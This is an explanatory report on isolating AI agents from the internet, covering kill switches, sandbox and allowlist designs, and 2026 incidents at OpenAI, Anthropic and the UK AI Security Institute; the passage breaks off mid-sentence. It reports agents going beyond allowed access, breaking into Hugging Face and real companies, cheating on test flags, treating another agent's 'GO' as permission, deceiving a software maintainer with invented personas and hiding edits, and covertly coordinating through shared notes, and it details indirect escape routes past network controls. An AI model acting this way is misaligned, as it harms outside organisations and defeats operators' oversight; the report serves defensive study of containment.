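# Cutting Advanced AI Systems Off from the Internet: Detection, Containment Options and Their Costs

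## What it means to cut an AI system off

Containment covers any measure that keeps an AI system from affecting anything outside an area its operators have approved. Operators set up some measures before the system starts, such as limits on which websites it can reach. Others are for emergencies. An operator who finds a system doing damage can end its network access but leave it running (a cut-off), or stop it entirely (a shutdown). A kill switch is a way to order either one quickly, prepared in advance.

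These were mostly questions for theorists until 2026, when AI models under test at several organisations reached outside computer systems without authorisation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the best-known case. "Pulling the plug" can mean several actions, though people often talk about it as one. An AI system is not all in one place, so these actions stop different harms.

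### Where the system is

A trained AI model is a set of very large files of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. The weights do nothing until a company loads them onto servers, usually racks of specialised chips in a data centre, which take in text and compute text in reply. Running the model takes far less computing power than training it did. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of emergency power cuts, points out that a finished model can therefore run in many places that could never have trained it, and that these places are smaller and harder to spot.

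An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions as well as write answers. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that crashes whenever a customer types a date in an unusual format. The model, running on its server, receives the request and writes a command, such as one to open the file that handles dates. A control program, called a harness, passes the command to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent's actions take place. The result goes back to the model as text, the model writes another command, and the loop repeats, possibly hundreds of times. The agent may need to download missing software. This requires outbound access, the ability of a program inside the sandbox to send traffic to other networks, including the internet. To deliver the repaired program, the agent also needs a password or digital token for the company's code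 store.

An AI model often runs outside the sandbox where its commands are carried out. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute. The model and the testing program both run outside the sandbox, and the program sends the model's commands in. The AI company Anthropic runs agents for its customers in a similar way, and its *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its control program the "brain" and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". A sandbox therefore confines the agent's actions, and the model's weights have to be protected separately.

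Sandboxes also differ in what they isolate. UK AISI rates them on which tools a model may use, how well they protect the host machine, and how they control network traffic. A sandbox can be strict in one respect and lax in another. The strictest network setting is an air gap, which allows no outside connection. An allowlist is looser and permits connections only to approved destinations.

The company in the example can stop its agent at several points. It can take the model's server offline, which stops the commands and every other job on that server. It can halt the control program, which leaves the model with no way to act. It can delete the sandbox, or keep it running and block its traffic. Or it can cancel the password, so that the agent can still reach the code store but cannot change anything there.

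Some of these stops may only interrupt an agent temporarily. Anthropic designed its service so that any part could fail without losing the customer's work. When a sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new one. When the control program crashes, a new copy reads the session log and resumes from the last recorded event. Customers want this, but it means that destroying one sandbox may only delay an agent that someone is trying to stop quickly. Anthropic also keeps passwords where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. It could have used passwords with narrow permissions instead, but that would have relied on a guess about what the model cannot do with a limited password, and models keep getting better.

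An incident from February 2026 shows how much it matters where people try to stop an AI system. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out an AI assistant called OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk. She messaged it to stop, but it kept deleting. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

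### Three meanings of "pulling the plug"

In the narrowest sense, cutting an AI system off means ending its outbound access. If the block covers every route, including indirect ones through other computers on the same network, an agent can no longer attack outside systems, send data away or copy model weights to another machine. It can still damage whatever is on its own side of the block. The date-fixing agent, for example, could still wipe the company's files or write a flaw into the program that the company later ships to its customers. A cut-off also doesn't recall anything that has already left, such as stolen data or a program the agent started on someone else's server. And it does little about a chatbot that helps a person plan a crime, since the person is the one who carries it out.

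"Pulling the plug" can also mean ending people's access to the system. In the clearest example so far, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. As Anthropic understood it, officials were worried that users had a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not that an AI was acting on its own. By 30 June the government had relaxed the order and Fable 5 was back worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

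A measure like this takes the tool away from all customers, not only those who misuse it. It does not erase the weights or switch off the servers, and it has no effect on agents that the developer runs for itself. In the best-known 2026 incident, for example, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The model behind most of the activity was an internal research prototype with no customers to disconnect.

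The third meaning is ending the supply of computing power. An operator can stop the process that runs the model, switch off the server or cut electricity to the building, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds kill switches on the chips. This stops everything the system does on those machines, including damage that nobody has noticed yet, whereas a network block might not. It also stops every other program on them. Copies elsewhere keep running, as do any ordinary programs that the agent left on other computers. The weights remain on disk, so anyone with access can start the model again. Colgan and colleagues write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

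In practice, operators combine these measures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Deactivation stopped the model from running, encryption made its files unusable without a key, and the access restriction limited who could restore it. These measures could not undo what the agents had already done on other companies' systems.

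The right measure depends on who or what is causing the harm. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts two cases. When a criminal uses a commercial model, the provider can block that person's network address or account. When an agent has left its contained environment without its operator knowing, stopping it may require several broader measures at once and more coordination between the companies involved.

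### Intent and behaviour

A show of bad intent is a poor trigger for cutting off an AI system, though much of the discussion of kill switches suggests using it by focusing on "malicious" or "rogue" AI.

Nobody can observe intentions directly, so people infer them from what others believe, want and do. The most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the person claims to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this approach is hard to apply to language models. Researchers disagree about what drives, if any, these models have. A model that contradicts itself is easy to catch, but a plain conversation includes no separate action to show which statement reflects its belief. Agents are somewhat easier to judge because they act. Many also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task,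 which gives investigators more evidence.

Even so, the same act can have two explanations. A coding agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing an aim of its own, or it may have misread or forgotten its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of such incidents from public sources, told its classifier to assume an ordinary error whenever it was uncertain, and still called the boundary inherently blurred. It expects error to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models become more capable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is more sceptical about the research. It compares studies of AI scheming with the ape-language experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour, and objects that the AI studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. It does not rule out scheming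 in future models. An operator with an agent loose on the network has to act before researchers settle this question.

Serious harm can also come from a model that is still working on the task it was given. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and broke into an outside company to do better on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named the search for solutions to the test as a primary driver. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. According to both accounts, the agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face. Both came out on 26 August, more than a month after the break-in, and drew on large numbers of reasoning traces. If motive is still open to interpretation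 at that point, responders can hardly judge an incident by it in the first hour.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes more everyday cases. A company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. A badly configured price-checking agent overloads another firm's service with requests. An agent browsing the web follows an instruction planted on a page and starts sending data out. The operator meant no harm in any of these cases, and the victim sees only the messages, the traffic or the loss.

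The model may also be following a malicious user's instructions. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers because its user told it to, the hospital needs it stopped just as urgently as if it had deviated from its instructions.

Operators act on behaviour, such as a connection to a destination off the allowlist or the use of a password that nobody issued to the agent. A monitor, often itself an AI model, reads the system's activity and raises alerts. It can raise a false alarm about harmless behaviour or miss harmful behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven warning signs. One is unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining permissions the agent was never given, which an operator can look for in a log. Another is scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires somebody to judge what the system's goals are.

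Motive matters for the response. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot readily stop it. Colgan and colleagues separate it from misuse and ordinary failure because in those two cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

### History of the idea

The idea of confining an AI is decades older than today's agents. Early proposals were to keep a powerful AI in a "box", a computer whose only link to the world is a narrow channel, such as a text screen, to its human operators. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, judged this impractical in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, because a mind much faster than its operators could eventually give them advice that set it free. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined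 a more limited variant, an "oracle" that only answers questions.

In 2016 researchers at Google's AI division DeepMind and at Oxford University took up a different problem, which the press called the "red button". An AI that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being switched off because interruptions reduce its reward. Their example was a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so trips outside bring less reward than they should and the robot learns to stay indoors. The researchers assumed that the off switch would work and looked for ways to keep interruptions from distorting what the machine learns. They wanted an agent that would not learn "to prevent (or seek!) being interrupted", a phrase from their paper quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists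 are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*.

### No single switch

No single button turns off an AI system that runs on many machines. "In a factory, it's one big switch," Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. He calls an AI kill switch more an aspiration than a reality. A company can turn off an individual server, but the strongest systems run across many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The Kill Switch Act does not assume a physical switch either. DW explains that a company given an order under the Act would disable or throttle a number of technical processes.

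How hard it is to cut an AI system off depends on distance and scale. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but he called a worldwide cut-off almost impossible.

The switches that do exist are controlled by different organisations. Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses in six steps, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the electricity grid. As the steps escalate, control passes to cloud providers, data-centre operators, network carriers and utilities. Even the June order to Anthropic, which the company willingly carried out on its own products, involved a second firm. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions.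 Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that whoever issues a shutdown order must first know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that it worked.

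## How isolation failed in 2026

To stop an attack by an AI system, someone has to know where it is coming from. In July 2026 Hugging Face shut a group of OpenAI's agents out of its servers without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI had not noticed what they were doing. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had also acted against real organisations.

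All these agents were taking tests of hacking skill. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the filters that keep customers from using a model for hacking, to measure the most it can do. Everyone outside the test then depends on the sandbox and its network limits to protect them.

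### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The agents could reach an internal store of software packages, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch new ones. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble with this store began in the spring. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. Four days later an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

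On 26 May agents reached the internet through the store for the first time. The same day, other agents used a separate web service, which they were allowed to browse through, to write to Hugging Face with users' leaked login tokens. OpenAI found no connection between that episode and the July break-in. An internal team saw some of the message-board activity and unauthorized internet access around this time, but the leaders who handled the July security response did not know how the agents had been using the board.

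Agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and launched a rebuilt version, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but the agents had a new one by that afternoon.

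On 10 July an agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The break-in to Hugging Face's own servers lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company's staff detected it and removed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. The company said that it did not know which model was behind them and that it had gone to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

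On 19 July, an alert about an attack on OpenAI's own research systems finally led the company to the agents, and responders began stopping the test runs that afternoon. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials during its clean-up, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

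Part of this account comes from Reuters, which cited people familiar with the investigation. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which retells the Reuters story, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. Two of the sources said OpenAI recognised its agent's work only after Hugging Face's post. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

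The length of the delay depends on where the count starts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the package store | 54 |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the run continue | 22 |
| 5 July | Responders find that the store has been taken over | 14 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | 11 |
| 11 July | The break-in to Hugging Face's servers begins | 8 |
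| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 |

For most of the 54 days, someone at OpenAI knew part of what was going on. One team had seen the forbidden access in May, and responders investigated twice before the break-in. But they had no shared understanding of what was happening and no reason to treat the behaviour as more than a nuisance in a test. The failure during the eight days was different, because no alarm at OpenAI drew attention to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigators, who had already come across the address of OpenAI's package store.

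The slow response may also have shaped the model. OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the break-in while the message board and the internet route were open, and agents running on that model rebuilt the board in July. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning traces from one of the training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

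OpenAI published a summary and the full technical report on 26 August, and they differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but used "could" in the technical report. Outsiders have little evidence against which to check either version. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the organisations behind Wijk and colleagues' investigation, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The history of the missed warnings in May and June therefore relies on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike.

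#### What the agents were after

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to reach the board.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that a flag would count only if they had reached it by the intended method, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterward. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

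One agent wrote in its reasoning trace that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". It treated the message as authorisation, although no human had given permission.

#### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a live product. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild servers and replace credentials across the company.

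According to OpenAI, the agents also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services, two of which they used to store data or relay traffic. Inside OpenAI, agents gained full control of a research cluster, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

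### Anthropic's unintended connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access, the reviewers found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six hit the same company. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

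The models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments, which were supplied by Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking tests for Anthropic. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody checked every connection before the tests or watched the logs during them.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. When it had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning trace that the company was real, but continued the attack. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added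 that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malicious code. One system leaked credentials when it ran the package, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

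The remaining model was an unreleased research model. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's systems. Late in the run it recognised the company's name, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, since the models had been told they were offline. It also noted that the newest of the three models had been the one to stop. Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation in a much longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had said they believed.

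The new interpretation came from experiments on the records of the runs. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that its commands had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems, while the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions during the incident. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that possibility more often but attacked about as often as before. When it was told bluntly that the server was live on the public internet, it did not publish the software by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

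The research model's decision to stop does not look dependable either. When Anthropic restarted it from around the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might still have stopped later, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was. Telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason worked far better. The model then ended the task this way every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

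Anthropic's first search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the review found no further case of similar severity. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but it relied on an AI model to recognise the misconduct of related models. Anthropic has so far made only a preliminary study of the January case.

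### The UK institute's open connection

On 24 July, Anthropic identified what Mythos 5 had done on PyPI. The next day, agents running on the same model began to act against real people during a test at AISI. Anthropic did not publish its account until 30 July.

To compare two practice networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have had access too. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the test investigated and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

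AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it seems, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent looked into who maintained the software project, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run what it had written. It left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and reused the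 accounts it had set up, much as OpenAI's agents had shared their findings on their message board.

The agent was again trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also never told the agents what they must not do on the internet, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its summary of the technical report. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well. It could not say when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real.

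AISI found no resulting real-world harm and credited this largely to people being careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

### Comparing the three

OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary that the company had tested and believed to be sound. Anthropic and Irregular never closed theirs, and AISI deliberately left its own open. Checking the connections before each run would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem, but it would not have helped OpenAI, whose boundary had a flaw that no one knew about. AISI needed to decide what agents were allowed to do on an open network and have someone watch them.

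OpenAI's case does not fit its category perfectly, because the agents that wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May went through a web service that OpenAI had given them. The company therefore had an open boundary as well as a broken one. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the more general weakness of having largely depended on one layer of defence, the way the environment was set up. All three organisations have since tightened their network rules.

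Hard or impossible tasks recur in all three cases. OpenAI's agents gathered around problems that no model had solved, two of Anthropic's models turned to real companies when they could not reach their practice targets, and some of AISI's agents had been led to think that there was no legitimate way to finish. The set-up of a test is therefore part of its containment. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully excuse the models, because some of AISI's runs were solvable and Mythos 5 continued after signs that the internet was real.

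It is unclear how common the behaviour is. It occurred in 7 of 141,006 runs at Anthropic and 10 of 122 at AISI, but these rates are hard to compare because every agent at AISI had a working connection, while most of Anthropic's runs may never have had one. OpenAI has not published a comparable count. There may also be more cases, since The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

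Anthropic's September assessment suggests that both the test environments and the models contributed to its incidents, whereas The Next Web blames the places where companies test models without their usual safeguards more than the models. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. But when it rebuilt a misconfigured challenge as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply on the real internet.

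## Limiting network access before a system runs

AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, then stopped them within about an hour. Limits that an operator sets before a run do not depend on anyone noticing in time. But they also make an agent less useful, so operators choose among several settings, from an open connection to none.

### From an open connection to an air gap

The agent in the earlier example has to repair a program that crashes on certain dates. With open internet access, it can do anything a programmer can do online, such as look up the error message, download a missing library or ask a question on a forum. The operator has to trust the model not to misuse that access and rely on a monitor to catch it if it does. The monitor has to be fast, because nobody can take back a message once a stranger has read it.

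An allowlist might let the agent reach only the company's code repository and one public library of software packages, which is enough for much routine programming. The operator has to trust every site on the list, including whatever visitors can do there. Some download sites, such as PyPI, also accept uploads, and an agent that can upload to a public site can send data to anyone. An allowlist therefore protects better if it limits actions as well as addresses, for example by letting the agent download from a site but not log in or post.

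The operator can instead keep copies of web pages and software packages on its own computers and let the agent use those. The agent can still install software and read documentation, but only the versions that were copied. It cannot follow current events, log in to an account or send anything to the sites it reads, so a form it fills in on a saved page never reaches the site. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude had submitted real forms on live pages and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use.

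An operator who uses stored copies has to trust both the software that serves them and their contents, because copying a malicious package doesn't make it safe. If staff fill an archive in advance, nothing needs to connect to the outside while the agent works. A service that fetches each page when the agent requests it is closer to a filtered internet connection, even if it keeps a copy afterwards.

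A stricter setting allows only one connection, to the model's API, the interface through which programs send text to a model and receive its replies. When the model runs outside the sandbox, some channel like this is needed to carry commands in and results out. The agent can work with whatever the operator put in the sandbox beforehand, so it can still fix the date problem if the program and all the libraries it needs are there. The operator has to trust the API provider to pass on only text. If the provider also lets models search the web, for instance, the operator has to make sure that this feature is off.

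An air gap removes that last connection, so the model also has to run inside the closed area, and somebody has to carry files in and results out. The agent can do much the same work as before if the operator has the model's weights and enough computers to run them. The operator still has to trust the people who carry things across and whoever checked the equipment for forgotten network links. An air gap is awkward for outside testers, who normally reach a company's model over the internet. They would have to work on the company's premises or get their own copy of the weights, and each extra copy would also need protecting. Still, Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think air-gapped testing may now be essential for the models with the strongest hacking skills, since OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network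 restrictions.

### Indirect paths

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection in July, but this limited them less than it should have. A package store like OpenAI's makes outside requests on behalf of other systems. An agent can use the store's connection if the store passes on a request it should have refused, or if the agent takes control of the store. An operator who inspects only the sandbox's own connections may miss this route and conclude that the sandbox is sealed.

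OpenAI calls this transitive access. A package store is one example. Computers in a research cluster usually share other services, such as storage, login systems, logging tools and the software that manages the cluster, and each of these may have a legitimate outside connection.

The operator can find indirect paths to the internet by listing everything the sandbox can reach, then everything those computers can reach, and so on until the list stops growing. If the list includes the internet, there is a path out, although using it may require a software flaw or a stolen password. Blocking the sandbox's own traffic to the internet does not close that path, so the operator has to cut the sandbox off from the shared service, or cut the service off from the internet and have staff load new packages another way. An emergency cut-off also has to break the path at one of these two points.

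Even a service with no outside connection can weaken isolation if agents use it to leave messages for each other, as OpenAI's agents did. Sandboxes are not fully separate if their agents can all write to the same folder.

The list of reachable computers is also valid only until the network changes. In a modern data centre, software sets the network rules, so a program with the right permissions can open a new connection. If an agent can obtain those permissions, it can expand its own network access. Operators therefore have to put the controls where neither the agent nor any service it might take over can change them.

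### The rules that companies and governments have published

OpenAI built its new rules, published on 26 August, around these weaknesses. High-risk jobs and jobs that run untrusted code may not reach the internet, either directly or through another system. They can get at most a cached service for particular tasks. Other research jobs can also use that service, and OpenAI may let them fetch live pages case by case. High-risk work has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster-wide infrastructure. Further controls are meant to stop jobs, and any service they have compromised, from changing their own network boundaries or creating new routes out. OpenAI also removed the package store from the research environment.

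Two months later OpenAI went further, saying that it would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's 23 October announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes an "offline world" for training and testing these models. The company had its strongest models attack the new boundary, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI says that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. If such paths existed, the environment that the models attacked was a connected network with many barriers, not an air-gapped one in the strict sense. OpenAI says that it has resumed training with stronger defences.

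In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. As one result, Anthropic says, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Connections that nobody thought to block therefore stay closed. This would not have prevented the incidents that the company disclosed in July, because those took place in test environments run by a partner. Anthropic acknowledges that the spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

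Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to adopt practices that it also follows itself. Hacking tests should run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. Partners should verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its task.

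Before an evaluation, partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants people to supervise this test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. These precautions make sense because the test asks the model to do what the sandbox is meant to prevent. When Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach something outside.

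Partners should confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot finish a task as intended often look for other ways to complete it. Confirming this is easiest when the tester already has a working solution. It is harder for tests at the limit of what models can do, where a problem that no model has solved may be very difficult or may be broken. Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which apply whether or not there is a connection. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this is false, a model that notices a working connection may decide, as Mythos 5 did, that the internet it sees must be simulated.

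In October Anthropic, like OpenAI, tightened its rules again. Southern reports that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI, which had used an open connection in July, announced tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs its tests in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

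Government guidance followed in the autumn. The most detailed guidance on networks is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI. The agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any connection that an agent needs. They also recommend that operators map and restrict the ways an agent could persist on other systems or communicate without permission, especially any channel it could use to copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Finally, they recommend discarding infrastructure after a single use, which would leave an agent nowhere to write notes for the next one.

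The agencies tell operators to design their security "with the expectation" that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in it. This is a big change from treating an escape as a rare accident, and the record of 2026 supports it. The agencies are a little more cautious than the companies about red-teaming. They recommend using both people and AI systems to attack the controls, but using AI systems only where an action outside the exercise could not harm critical systems.

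In November the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and giving it short-lived credentials that staff can cancel quickly. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice on wording. A well-phrased instruction can make a violation less likely, but network restrictions still have to block the violation if the model ignores the instruction.

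The US and Australian documents mainly cover training and testing. The US agencies say their practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, while the Australian publication leaves out agents in everyday operation. The two documents don't give a complete set of network rules to ordinary companies that run coding agents or to customers of the big developers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the US practices as voluntary, but also as the federal government's most detailed guidance so far on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

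### How much extra layers help

OpenAI argues for using several layers of controls because agents would have to get past all of them at once, but it says the controls must be independent of each other. A simple example with made-up numbers shows how much the argument depends on that independence.

Suppose that an operator has three layers of isolation and each fails one time in ten. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all three fail together is

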